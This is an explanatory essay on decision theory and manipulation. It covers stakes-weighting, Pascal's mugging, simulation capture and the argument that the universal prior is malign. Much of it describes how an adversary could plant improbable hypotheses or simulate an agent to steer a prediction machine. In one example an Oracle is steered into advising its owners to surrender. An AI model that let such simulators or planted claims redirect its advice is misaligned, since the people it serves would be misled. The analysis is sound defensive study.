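# Does weighting hypotheses by their stakes protect an agent from planted, improbable hypotheses?

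## Stakes, probabilities and planted hypotheses

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or machine, should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. Under the standard theory, the agent weighs each possibility by how likely it is and by how much the choice would matter if it were real. Someone who wants to steer the agent can tamper with either weight, by trying to make a false possibility look likely or by describing an unlikely one in which the choice would matter so much that the agent has to consider it anyway. Philosophers know the second tactic from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

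### Expected utility, one hypothesis at a time

An agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives to it. An agent's bets can reveal its credences. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (David Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of someone who trusts a forecast of a 37% chance of rain and would therefore bet on rain at odds of 30% but not at 40%. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it. Under the expected utility rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

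The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, since the walker stays dry but is encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

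The same answer comes out if one goes through the weather instead of the actions. If it rains, taking the umbrella is better by 5, and 0.6 × 5 = 3. If it stays dry, taking it is worse by 5, and 0.4 × 5 = 2. The difference is 1, which is the gap between the two expected utilities. In general, for two actions a and b and a set of hypotheses h of which exactly one is true:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(h) × [U(a,h) − U(b,h)]

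Here P(h) is the agent's credence in h, and U(a,h) is the utility of doing a if h is true. The equation holds as long as the choice does not affect which hypothesis is true, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

The stakes of a hypothesis are the difference in utility between the best and the worst available action if that hypothesis is true. Rain and dry weather both have stakes of 5 for the walker. When there are only two actions, the stakes are the size of the term in square brackets. When there are more, a hypothesis can shift the comparison between any two actions by at most its credence times its stakes. Stakes-weighting means letting a hypothesis influence a choice in proportion to that product. Anyone who maximises expected utility already does this for each hypothesis, so stakes-weighting needs no separate justification.

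A change in stakes alone can reverse a choice. In a second version of the umbrella case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the utilities at 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unencumbered. The credences and the ranking of the outcomes stay the same. But rain now counts for 0.6 × (4 − 2) = 1.2 in favour of the umbrella and dry weather for 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 1.6 against it, so the walker should leave it at home.

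The absolute size of a stakes figure means little by itself, since multiplying every utility by a thousand leaves every choice unchanged. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, starts from the same rearrangement of expected utility but defines the stakes in a proposition as the loss from acting on it if it is false, divided by the gain from acting on it if it is true. This ratio determines how confident an agent must be before acting on the proposition. Because absolute size cancels out, a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a prize, has the same stakes whether the prize is £1 or £1,000, which Russell grants is a bit counter-intuitive. For questions about manipulation, the plain difference in utility is more useful, because the agent weighs a planted hypothesis against all the others in a single decision, on a single scale.

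By this definition, a hypothesis can involve outcomes of any size and still have no stakes. Suppose a trillion people in a distant galaxy are about to die, and nothing the walker does can help them. Their deaths are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so they cancel out. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its classic foundations, made this idea a postulate. As *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* states it, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, their differences within that event settle which one to prefer.

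A theory on which nothing is at stake should not affect a decision either, however probable the theory is. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe an agent who has 90% credence in one theory of rational choice and 10% in another. The two available options are equally good on the first theory but $980,000 apart on the second. The agent should do what is best on the second theory, because it has nothing to lose on the first. MacAskill and colleagues also defend a more general policy of hedging, which is to pick the option that does best on the hypothesis with much higher stakes, provided that the credences are not very different. Pascal's mugging tests what happens without that condition.

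### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" (from a world in which ours is a computer simulation) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers.

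Yudkowsky accepts that the threat is extremely improbable, more so than its short description suggests, because it requires an outer world with gigantic computers and a mugger in contact with someone there. But the improbability is nowhere near as extreme as the size of 3↑↑↑↑3. If the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3, so the expected harm would far outweigh the loss of five dollars.

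An early commenter on the post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. For all anyone knows, typing QWERTYUIOP might set off a catastrophe in some outer world, yet nobody avoids typing it for that reason. This objection is about stakes in the exact sense. If "the mugger kills unless paid" and "the mugger kills if paid" are equally probable, their contributions cancel. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Even a slight tendency to do so is enough to upset this balance. With N lives under threat, the two hypotheses together contribute N times the difference between their credences, which outweighs five dollars unless that difference is smaller than about 1/N. It is hard to see why an honest estimate would put the two credences that close together.

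Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue, with Blaise Pascal as the victim and a promise in place of the threat. The mugger offers to take Pascal's wallet now and return double its value tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times its value. Pascal declines, but puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal declines again because, although there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres, he thinks the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower, and the mugger probably does not have that much. So far Pascal is safe, because his credence falls as the promise grows.

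Then the mugger claims magical powers. Pascal gives this a credence of one in a quadrillion, and a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise, however generous. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, or one util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair exchange, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 utils for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He admits that his utility function is unbounded, meaning that it has no maximum. But he loses the wallet because he gave a single credence for every possible promise, which left the mugger free to choose the stakes afterwards.

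The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes Pascal's original argument, which assigns infinite utility to wagering for God if God exists, so any positive credence in God is enough to favor the wager. A familiar reply is that rival gods could also offer infinite rewards. Pascal's mugging uses only finite quantities, so its problem is separate from the paradoxes of infinity, as the EA Forum's entry on it notes. Rival possibilities in the mugging cancel only if their expected values happen to match.

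### Four ways to plant a hypothesis

A planted hypothesis is one whose credence or apparent stakes someone has raised in order to steer the agent. The easiest way to plant one is to assert it. Bostrom's mugger concedes that "Trust me!" is not conclusive and maintains only that it counts a little in favour of what he says. But an assertion supports a hypothesis only if people are likelier to make it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and swindlers make extravagant claims too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that if a stranger opens with an outrageous, self-serving story and the story is false, the stranger has already shown that nobody should trust them. This argument may well lower the credence, but it does not lower it to zero, and the mugger's calculation works with any credence above zero.

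Forged evidence can be more persuasive than bare assertion. The mugger in the dialogue says that his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes are telltale signs of an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension". His evidence is a joke, but a competent forger also produces what the agent would expect to observe if the hypothesis were true. An umbrella seller might tamper with the forecast. In the first version of the umbrella example, if the walker's credence in rain starts at 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home is better by 2 expected utils. If the false forecast raises that credence to 0.6, taking an umbrella is better by 1, so the walker buys one.

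A third method, simulation capture, leaves the agent's evidence unchanged but creates more situations in which an agent could have that evidence. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent prediction machine, whose owners consult it about whether to go to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation. If some other civilisation runs millions of short simulations of the consultation that take little compute, the Oracle has reason to think that it is probably inside one of them. It then predicts whatever the simulators would choose to show it. The simulators can therefore influence the owners' decision without communicating with them.

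The last method is to exploit a known feature of the agent's prior, the credences it starts from before it has any evidence. An agent might use the universal prior, for example, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. Yudkowsky points out that this prior counts only the length of the program, not the time or memory needed to run it. Someone who knows this can pick an enormous quantity with a brief description, such as 3↑↑↑↑3. The choice of programming language also matters. Matolcsi notes that in a sufficiently contrived language, a very short program can express the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Matolcsi objects that the choice of language is arbitrary, but it would also give anyone who helps design the agent a way to favour a hypothesis they want to plant.

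### Probability attacks and stakes attacks

A probability attack steers an agent by making a hypothesis more probable from the agent's point of view. A stakes attack leaves the hypothesis improbable but gives it very large stakes. To illustrate both, suppose an agent must choose between actions a and b, and that a is better by a million utils in base reality (the world that isn't a simulation).

In the probability attack, an adversary runs 999 brief copies of the agent's situation, and in each copy b is better by one util. The agent cannot tell the copies from the original and spreads its credence evenly over all thousand, so it gives base reality a credence of 0.001. In the stakes attack, a stranger only describes a hypothesis on which b is better by 10¹⁹ utils, and the agent gives it a credence of one in a trillion.

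| Attack | Hypothesis | Credence | Advantage of a over b | Credence × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability attack | Base reality | 0.001 | +1,000,000 | +1,000 |
| Probability attack | One of the copies | 0.999 | −1 | −0.999 |
| Stakes attack | The stranger is lying | almost 1 | +1,000,000 | about +1,000,000 |
| Stakes attack | The stranger's claim is true | 10⁻¹² | −10¹⁹ | −10,000,000 |

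An agent that acts on the most probable hypothesis chooses b under the probability attack, as the adversary wants, and ignores the stranger. An agent that maximises expected utility adds up the last column. It chooses a despite the 999 copies, because the expected utility of a is about 999 utils higher, but it gives in to the stranger, because the expected utility of giving in is about nine million utils higher.

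Stakes-weighting does not stop all probability attacks. The umbrella seller's forged forecast works on an expected utility maximiser because rain and dry weather have equal stakes. Stakes-weighting screens out only probable hypotheses with low stakes.

The attack with copies is also harder to carry out than the stranger's. To beat the expected utility maximiser, the adversary in the example would need more than a million copies, so it would have to put more at stake in them in total than the agent has at stake in base reality. The stranger only has to state a number. If the agent divides its credence by a thousand, the stranger can offset this by multiplying the claim by a thousand, unless the agent's utility is bounded or its credence shrinks in proportion to the claim, as it would under a leverage penalty.

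In the discussion under the 2024 post, Matolcsi wrote that probabilities are "hackable by simulations" but that expected values are not hackable in the same way, since an agent has little reason to care what happens in a tiny simulation. Another commenter objected that anyone could subject an agent swayed by such considerations to one Pascal's mugging after another until it died. Both remarks can be true, which raises the question of whether defending an agent against manipulation of its probabilities makes it vulnerable to improbable hypotheses with high stakes.

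## How an adversary can make a false hypothesis probable

The agent in the last example split its credence evenly between its real situation and 999 copies. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that an adversary could bring a careful agent to this point. He argued in 2016 that an agent could follow an ideal method of prediction without error and still come to expect that strangers in another world control what it will see next. The argument involves no forged evidence or messages. The prediction method starts from the universal prior, which Christiano calls "malign".

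### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Suppose an agent records its observations as a string of 0s and 1s. It gives every computer program that could print such a string a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an agent that has seen 0101 predicts the next bit by comparing the totals for 01010 and 01011.

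Some computer scientists regard this as a solution to the problem of induction, because the method learns any pattern that a computer could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the guarantee behind this view. A predictor's loss on each bit is minus the logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit of loss and a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. If an agent mixes many hypotheses and gives hypothesis i the initial weight w(i), then on any sequence at all:

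agent's total loss − total loss of hypothesis i ≤ −log w(i)

With weights of 2⁻ᴸ, the right-hand side is L, the length of the program. If the true hypothesis is a program of 1,000 bits, the agent can lose at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start.

This guarantee limits the agent's total loss but not when the loss occurs. An adversary who wants to change one decision needs the agent to make only one large error, at the time of that decision. The agent could give the truth a probability of 1/1,000 at that point and use only about ten of the 1,000 bits of loss that the guarantee allows.

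The method is also impossible to carry out exactly, as Sterkenburg shows with a short version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always adding a bit to which the predictor assigns no more probability than the other. Any method that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable, and real agents can only approximate the universal prior.

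An adversary can exploit the requirement that a program print the agent's own observations. Simulating the whole universe does not do this by itself. The program also needs a pointer, an instruction that picks out one place in the universe and turns what happens there into bits. A hypothesis about the agent's observations therefore consists of laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer. The laws and starting conditions may be short. Simulating the entire universe may even take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state and the prior ignores running time. But the pointer is long. Picking out one of 10²⁴ equally conspicuous planets takes about 80 bits, and the program must then find a particular camera or keyboard on that planet.

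### Worlds inside short programs

Xu introduces Christiano's argument with a toy programming language called python^10, in which a programmer must type each character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write a long program is almost always to type out one command, exec, which runs ordinary Python code, and write everything else in Python. Any security hole in Python then affects nearly every short program in python^10. Similarly, the shortest program that prints an agent's observations might generate them through something other than the agent's own world.

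Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person's surroundings, the second the whole Earth, the third the whole universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. If the fourth program is among the shortest, those inhabitants control part of the prediction.

The argument that an adversary could make a false hypothesis probable starts from the claim that very short programs can produce worlds with intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Xu allows about 6 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction to read off one cell at intervals, for a total of 16, and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. Xu supports it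 with a self-replicating pattern of 12 cells in a related game, but that pattern is far simpler than intelligent life.

Some of the inhabitants then work out the laws of their world and see that they are simple. They infer that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior must give their world some weight, and they look for the places in it that a short program would be likely to read. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells that were alive at the start. They also simulate other worlds to find people who are about to use the prior to make an important decision. They copy such a person's past observations, bit by bit, into the places they expect a program to read. Up to the moment of decision, the program containing their world has predicted everything correctly, so it has lost no weight. They then write whatever continuation will push the decision the way they want.

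A program that predicts well and then deviates need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well. The program contains only the laws of a simple world. Those laws produce inhabitants who plan the deception, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

The simulators also gain weight by being selective. The true hypothesis must specify one observer among everything in the universe, whereas the simulators can ignore anyone whose decisions do not interest them or who uses a programming language in which the simulators' world takes a long description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the simulators' weight by between 10⁹ and 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits.

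These numbers are too imprecise to show whether the simulators win. Forty bits is five bytes, while Xu's range for the length of the simulators' world spans 990 bytes. Xu stresses that the argument needs only one world of interested agents that is simple compared with other hypotheses that predict equally well, but nobody has exhibited such a world or measured the complexity of the true hypothesis it would have to beat.

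### The Oracle's reasoning

Matolcsi's story of the Oracle illustrates the same result without measuring programs. The Oracle is a prediction machine whose owners are deciding whether to go to war with aliens or accept their demands. For each choice, they ask it how likely humanity's president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis. On ordinary evidence, war is the better option because humanity would almost certainly win and the demands are burdensome and unjust.

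The Oracle then considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on simulations. Since simulated copies of the consultation could far outnumber the real one, it concludes that it is probably in a simulation, most likely one that takes little compute because it contains only the Oracle and its observations. It decides that a natural motive for running such a simulation is to influence Oracles in base reality that reason the same way.

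Next, the Oracle estimates what such simulators want. In the story, human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show a simulated Oracle a satisfied president after surrender and a dissatisfied one after war. In this case of simulation capture, the Oracle honestly reports that surrender is more likely to lead to approval, and its owners give up their territory.

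Matolcsi thinks that the universal prior adds little except a way to handle infinities. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so their ratio has no meaning until someone chooses a measure, which assigns weights to all the moments so that the total is finite. The universal prior provides a measure by giving more weight to moments that a shorter program can describe. The simulators may then need only one simulation, if it is somewhere easy to describe in a simple world. Matolcsi finds this weighting strange. One friend who accepts it remarked that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have benefited humanity's souls, because a conspicuous event makes everything near it easier to describe.

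The Oracle and its owners can reasonably hold different credences. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer on the border protests that nobody who wanted to influence an Oracle would bother to simulate a farmer's life in detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has just heard. The farmer's experience is evidence against a simulation that contains only the Oracle, but the Oracle does not have that evidence. Matolcsi mainly argues, however, that the owners should have asked about expected value instead of probability.

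The guess about the simulators' values is the weakest step in the story. A commenter on the post argued that no amount of computing power would reveal them, since agents with almost any goal could have a reason to run such simulations. A reply defending the post called the Oracle's assumptions about motives "pretty speculative" but maintained that the Oracle is probably in some simulation. If the Oracle has no idea which way the simulators would push its prediction, their influence on it cancels out. Even slight information about this would stop the influence from cancelling, as in the case of the mugger who might keep his word.

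The simulators might also prevent the cancellation themselves. Xu imagines 100 worlds with equal influence and conflicting aims. Each intervenes with a probability of 1%, so each gets a hundredth of the gains on average. Matolcsi suggests that all the simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and provides it. Both ideas require civilisations to predict one another well enough to cooperate, even though they can never communicate, and neither author shows that they could.

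### The real planet and its simulation

The version with program lengths does allow a direct comparison between truth and deception. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the name Predictoria to the world where an agent uses the universal prior, and Adversaria to the simulators' world. It quotes a comparison by the writer Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws of physics. In this comparison, the simulators have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each simulation is something like a full physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

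| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Predictoria simulated in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The shared laws | The shared laws |
| Starting conditions | Those of Predictoria's universe | Those of Adversaria's universe |
| Pointer | To the planet Predictoria | To one simulation |

The laws are equally long in both columns. Adversaria's computers, nanobots and motives do not appear in the table because they develop from its starting conditions. If the starting conditions and pointers are also about equally long, each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real planet. Wei Dai concludes that the trillion simulations together far outweigh it, as long as civilisations like Predictoria fairly often become ones like Adversaria.

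Running a trillion simulations helps Adversaria less than it seems to, however, because all the programs that begin with the same description of a world share that world's weight. A pointer to one of a trillion equally conspicuous simulations must be about 40 bits longer than a pointer to a lone simulation, which cancels the gain from running a trillion. Adversaria could still have an advantage if its simulations take up a larger share of their world's weight than Predictoria does of its own. Adversaria's inhabitants might fill their universe with simulated decision-makers, while a real planet like Predictoria occupies a tiny part of a universe of stars, dust and empty space.

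Wyeth at first rejected the argument because Adversaria's program also has to specify the planet it is simulating, but conversations at a conference changed Wyeth's mind. The universal prior does not favour hypotheses in which a machine is doing the predicting over ones in which the observations come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a brain or a robot. Adversaria's program saves most of these bits, because simulators who want to influence decisions simulate only places where someone makes decisions.

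The question is then whether describing the physics of Adversaria takes more bits than pointing to one inhabited planet and the agent on it. Wyeth does not know, but thinks the pointer cannot be much longer than the description of the physics. Intelligent life would pervade Adversaria, so a program that describes its physics already contains most of a description of intelligence.

Wyeth compares the argument to a case for intelligent design: it is surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe, and we should find out what it wants. Most people would not be persuaded because they assume that only thinking things ask such questions, but an agent with the universal prior starts without that assumption.

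Xu suggests that the problem may come from the oddity of the universal prior and that a prior which penalises slow programs might reduce it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, reviewed Xu's post and thinks the danger is more general. In Kosoy's view, an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations and can reason well about what other civilisations would do. Kosoy expects any powerful agent to have the first and third features, so a robust defence would probably have to remove the second. Kosoy describes the review as informal and leaves the mathematical analysis for later work.

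The true hypothesis gains probability over time, because whenever an important moment passes without interference, the hypotheses that predicted interference at that moment are ruled out. Wei Dai replies that simulators could shut down each simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, so that the threat never ends. But Wyeth points out that a complete program must also specify when the interference happens. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as history goes on, and an agent in Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere. Wyeth adds that this could take many years and that the fear would be strongest around important decisions, which is when an adversary would want it.

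### What the simulators would have to manage

Even after changing sides on this point, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because so much has to be true of Adversaria. Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there, because if the program had to spell out what intelligence is, it would be simpler to point to the real agent. Life probably has to appear fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be too long. Adversaria also needs a great deal of computing power and may need to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and the agent there must be able to work out roughly what Adversaria would do. Each of these conditions could hold, but nobody can confidently estimate the probability that they all do. However, a requirement that one civilisation in a thousand meets adds a penalty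 of only about ten bits.

The inhabitants must also want to influence other worlds. They can never visit those worlds or learn whether they succeeded, and they could use the computing power for other things. Xu treats the amount of computing power needed as an empirical question and notes that a civilisation could spread it over many target worlds. Wyeth suspects that caring about such influence at all may rest on a philosophical mistake.

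The simulators would also have trouble controlling the program's output. The instruction that prints a bit has no effect on the world the program simulates, so the simulators living in that world cannot see which part of it the instruction reads. They can only guess and write their message in many likely places at once. Xu reports Christiano's reply that this difficulty does not count specially against the simulators. The true hypothesis also has to read its bits from an awkward place, such as a person's keyboard from a certain date onwards, and nobody built the keyboard to be easy for a program to find. The reply shows that the simulators' task is not hopeless, but it does not show that their guesses would reach enough of the right programs.

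Putnam's result raises a further problem for the simulators. If they live in a computable world, they cannot run the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. The people they can simulate use some computable substitute, and a practical substitute would favour programs that finish quickly. A program that runs a universe until life evolves and then waits for that life to simulate other universes is extremely slow, so such a substitute would give it almost no weight. The simulators could therefore influence the universal prior, but not the fast methods used by the people they can simulate.

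One response is that influence does not require exact simulation. An adviser can learn what impresses a committee without reproducing its deliberations. How much the simulators could achieve with approximate knowledge is an open question. Matolcsi gives a different answer in a footnote, calling questions about computability "basically irrelevant" because the simulators could live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. This avoids the problem but gives up the comparison of program lengths, so the argument rests on counting alone.

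The danger also depends on how rarely anyone uses the universal prior. Suppose a universe contains 2⁸⁰ places that a program might read, and only 2¹⁰ of them belong to people who base decisions on the prior. The true hypothesis needs about 80 bits to locate one of these people. Simulators who copy only such people need about 10, and this 70-bit advantage can offset the bits needed to describe their own world. If such people occupied nearly all the places, the advantage would disappear. A commenter on Matolcsi's post makes the same point with an unlimited number of uses, where both hypotheses would need equally many bits to locate a user. The most exposed agent would be the first in its world to use the prior, and would use it for a high-stakes decision.

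No such agent exists, because nobody can compute the prior, but the argument could still apply to something computable. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposed a version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, and that keeps a similar limit on total loss. Another replied that limiting running time would usually exclude the true hypothesis too, because simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation. The method would then rely on whatever shortcuts it found, and the two commenters disagreed about whether a limit on total loss would stop a shortcut with aims of its own from making one false prediction at a crucial moment.

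### Counting simulations

If the program lengths drop out, the answer depends on whether an agent should think it is probably in a simulation when simulations outnumber the real thing. Bostrom (2003) made this reasoning famous with the simulation argument. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, points out that Bostrom never concluded that we are probably simulated and seems to have put the chance at about one in three. To conclude that we are probably simulated, we would have to assume that simulated people greatly outnumber real ones, and it is hard to see what evidence could support this. Our evidence about computers and future technology comes from the world we see, and if that world is simulated, the evidence reveals little about the world outside it.

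Thomas replaces the premise with a weaker one. The agent estimates how many simulated people there would be for each real one if the agent itself were real, because its evidence about the world would then be reliable. Suppose that, on this assumption, it assigns a 90% chance to nobody simulating people like it and a 10% chance to there being 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are at least this expected ratio if the agent considers itself equally likely to be any of the people in its situation.

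This example illustrates the proof. If being real in a world with simulations gets one unit of probability, then being real in a world without them gets nine, because it is nine times as likely as the first possibility, and being simulated gets 100, because it is 100 times as likely as the first. The two ways of being real total 10 units, so the odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, and the agent should be about 91% confident that it is simulated.

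This result depends heavily on whether the 10% is conditional on the agent being real. Thomas's agent gives the world with simulations a credence of 10% on the assumption that the agent itself is real, and ends up with a credence of about 92% that the simulations exist. If the agent instead gave that world an unconditional credence of 10%, its credence that it is simulated would be only 0.1 × 100/101, or about 9.9%. Thomas's reason for using the conditional credence is that ordinary evidence is informative only if the agent is real. A sceptic can reply that a calculation that turns an unlikely technology into a near certainty gives us reason to doubt its starting point.

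Thomas's proof also assumes that nothing else the agent knows bears on whether it is simulated, which is doubtful in ordinary life. Most of our universe appears to be old, vast and lifeless, and simulators would probably fake the empty parts. We therefore have evidence that we are not simulated if we know that the emptiness is real, but not if we know only that the universe looks empty. A similar problem arises with any detail of daily life that future simulators could not reconstruct, such as the exact weather on one's street this morning. Our picture of the future, taken at face value, contains many simulated people, but none of them sees exactly what we see. To think that we might be among them, we have to set aside such details while keeping the rest of the picture, which critics of the classic argument have called selective scepticism.

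A better defence starts from the agent's credences before it observes anything. The agent compares a world in which its future observations occur at ground level with similar worlds in which they occur in the first simulation, the second simulation and so on. If it has no reason to think any of these worlds is more likely than the others, seeing this morning's weather does not favour the ground level, because the weather is the same in all of them. The defence relies on a judgement about which worlds count as similar, and that judgement does not follow from any theorem.

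For the same reason, an adversary who openly ran copies might not persuade anyone. Suppose people at the ground level create 100 simulated worlds, each of these creates another 100, and those create none. About 99% of the worlds then contain no simulations, so an agent that finds simulations in its own world has some evidence that it is near the ground level. Thomas uses this example to reject the common idea that discovering many simulations must make it more likely that we are in one.

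Simulation capture avoids both difficulties. The simulators in Matolcsi's story build each copy so that the Oracle in it observes exactly what a real Oracle would. If many such copies exist, the case for spreading credence over them is about as strong as it can be. Whether anyone runs them is conjecture, but on Thomas's reasoning the Oracle does not have to think it likely. If the Oracle thinks that, given that it is real, there is one chance in a thousand that someone runs a million copies of its situation, the expected ratio of copies to real Oracles is 1,000, and it should be almost certain that it is a copy. As in Pascal's mugging, the large claimed number makes up for its improbability, but here it raises a credence instead of an expected utility.

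## Why cheap simulations lose their influence when stakes count

An agent that is almost certain it is a simulated copy may still have good reason to act as if it were real, because its choice would change very little in one of a million short simulations but might change a great deal in base reality. If the agent weighs stakes as well as probabilities, simulators therefore can't steer it just by running many copies of it.

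### Acting as if in base reality

Matolcsi makes this argument in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, using the example of the alien crisis facing the Oracle's owners. In base reality, their decision determines who controls large parts of the universe, and the winners could later use the planets there to run millions of simulations. In a simulation that takes little compute, their decision affects only the small world the simulators have provided. Someone who wants the world as a whole to go well, and who thinks helping a million people matters far more than helping one, should care mainly about deciding well in base reality.

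Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to writing the post. Simulators might take a special interest in people who think about simulations, so Matolcsi sees a decent chance of being in a short simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky. Yet Matolcsi would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the winnings would be worthless in a simulation that is about to end, whereas $100 lost in base reality could have done some good.

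In a sequence of posts from May 2026, Matolcsi calls this the Reverse Pascal's Wager. The gods (here, the simulators) almost certainly exist, but far more is at stake if they do not, so one should act as if they did not. The arithmetic is the same as in Pascal's original wager, except that the improbable, high-stakes hypothesis is now that the gods do not exist. Anyone who accepts this argument acts on a hypothesis they consider very improbable, because so much depends on their choice if it is true.

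Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes a blunter version from the futurist Michael Vassar. If you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. This is good advice only if the patients lose little by following it. If enough of them spend their families' savings on acting like Napoleon, their combined losses could outweigh whatever the real Napoleon gains. Losses in simulations could add up in the same way, so the argument depends on the total stakes across all of them.

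### Sleeping Beauty's bets

An agent that reasons this way will bet at odds that differ from its credences. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Philosophers disagree about what credence she should have in heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

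In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi offers Beauty a bet on heads at every waking. Suppose she wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Half the time she wins $2 once, and half the time she loses $1 twice, so on average she breaks even. At any worse odds she should refuse, so she bets as if heads had a probability of 1/3. A halfer can use these odds without giving up her credence of 1/2, as long as she remembers that she will make the bet twice if the coin landed tails.

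The right odds also depend on what Beauty values. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) offers her a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She should pay up to about 67p for it if she wants the largest total for all her wakings, because she collects twice after tails, but only up to 50p if she cares about the average per waking. Armstrong derives both prices from the fair coin and Beauty's preferences, without settling what credence she should have when she wakes.

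Matolcsi gets a similar result with chocolate. Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number generator succeeds, with probability p. If eating two pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the repeated experience adds nothing, she is indifferent when p is about 0.38, because after tails the generator gives her two chances at a single benefit. Her evidence about the coin is the same in both cases.

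Beauty can sometimes get the best total winnings by reasoning from her credences in the ordinary way, though these examples might suggest that she should ignore her credences and look only at the total. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) shows when this works. In one case, Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers only the current waking expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But over the whole experiment, always pressing Right would earn her 2 on average, and always pressing Left would earn her 1.5.

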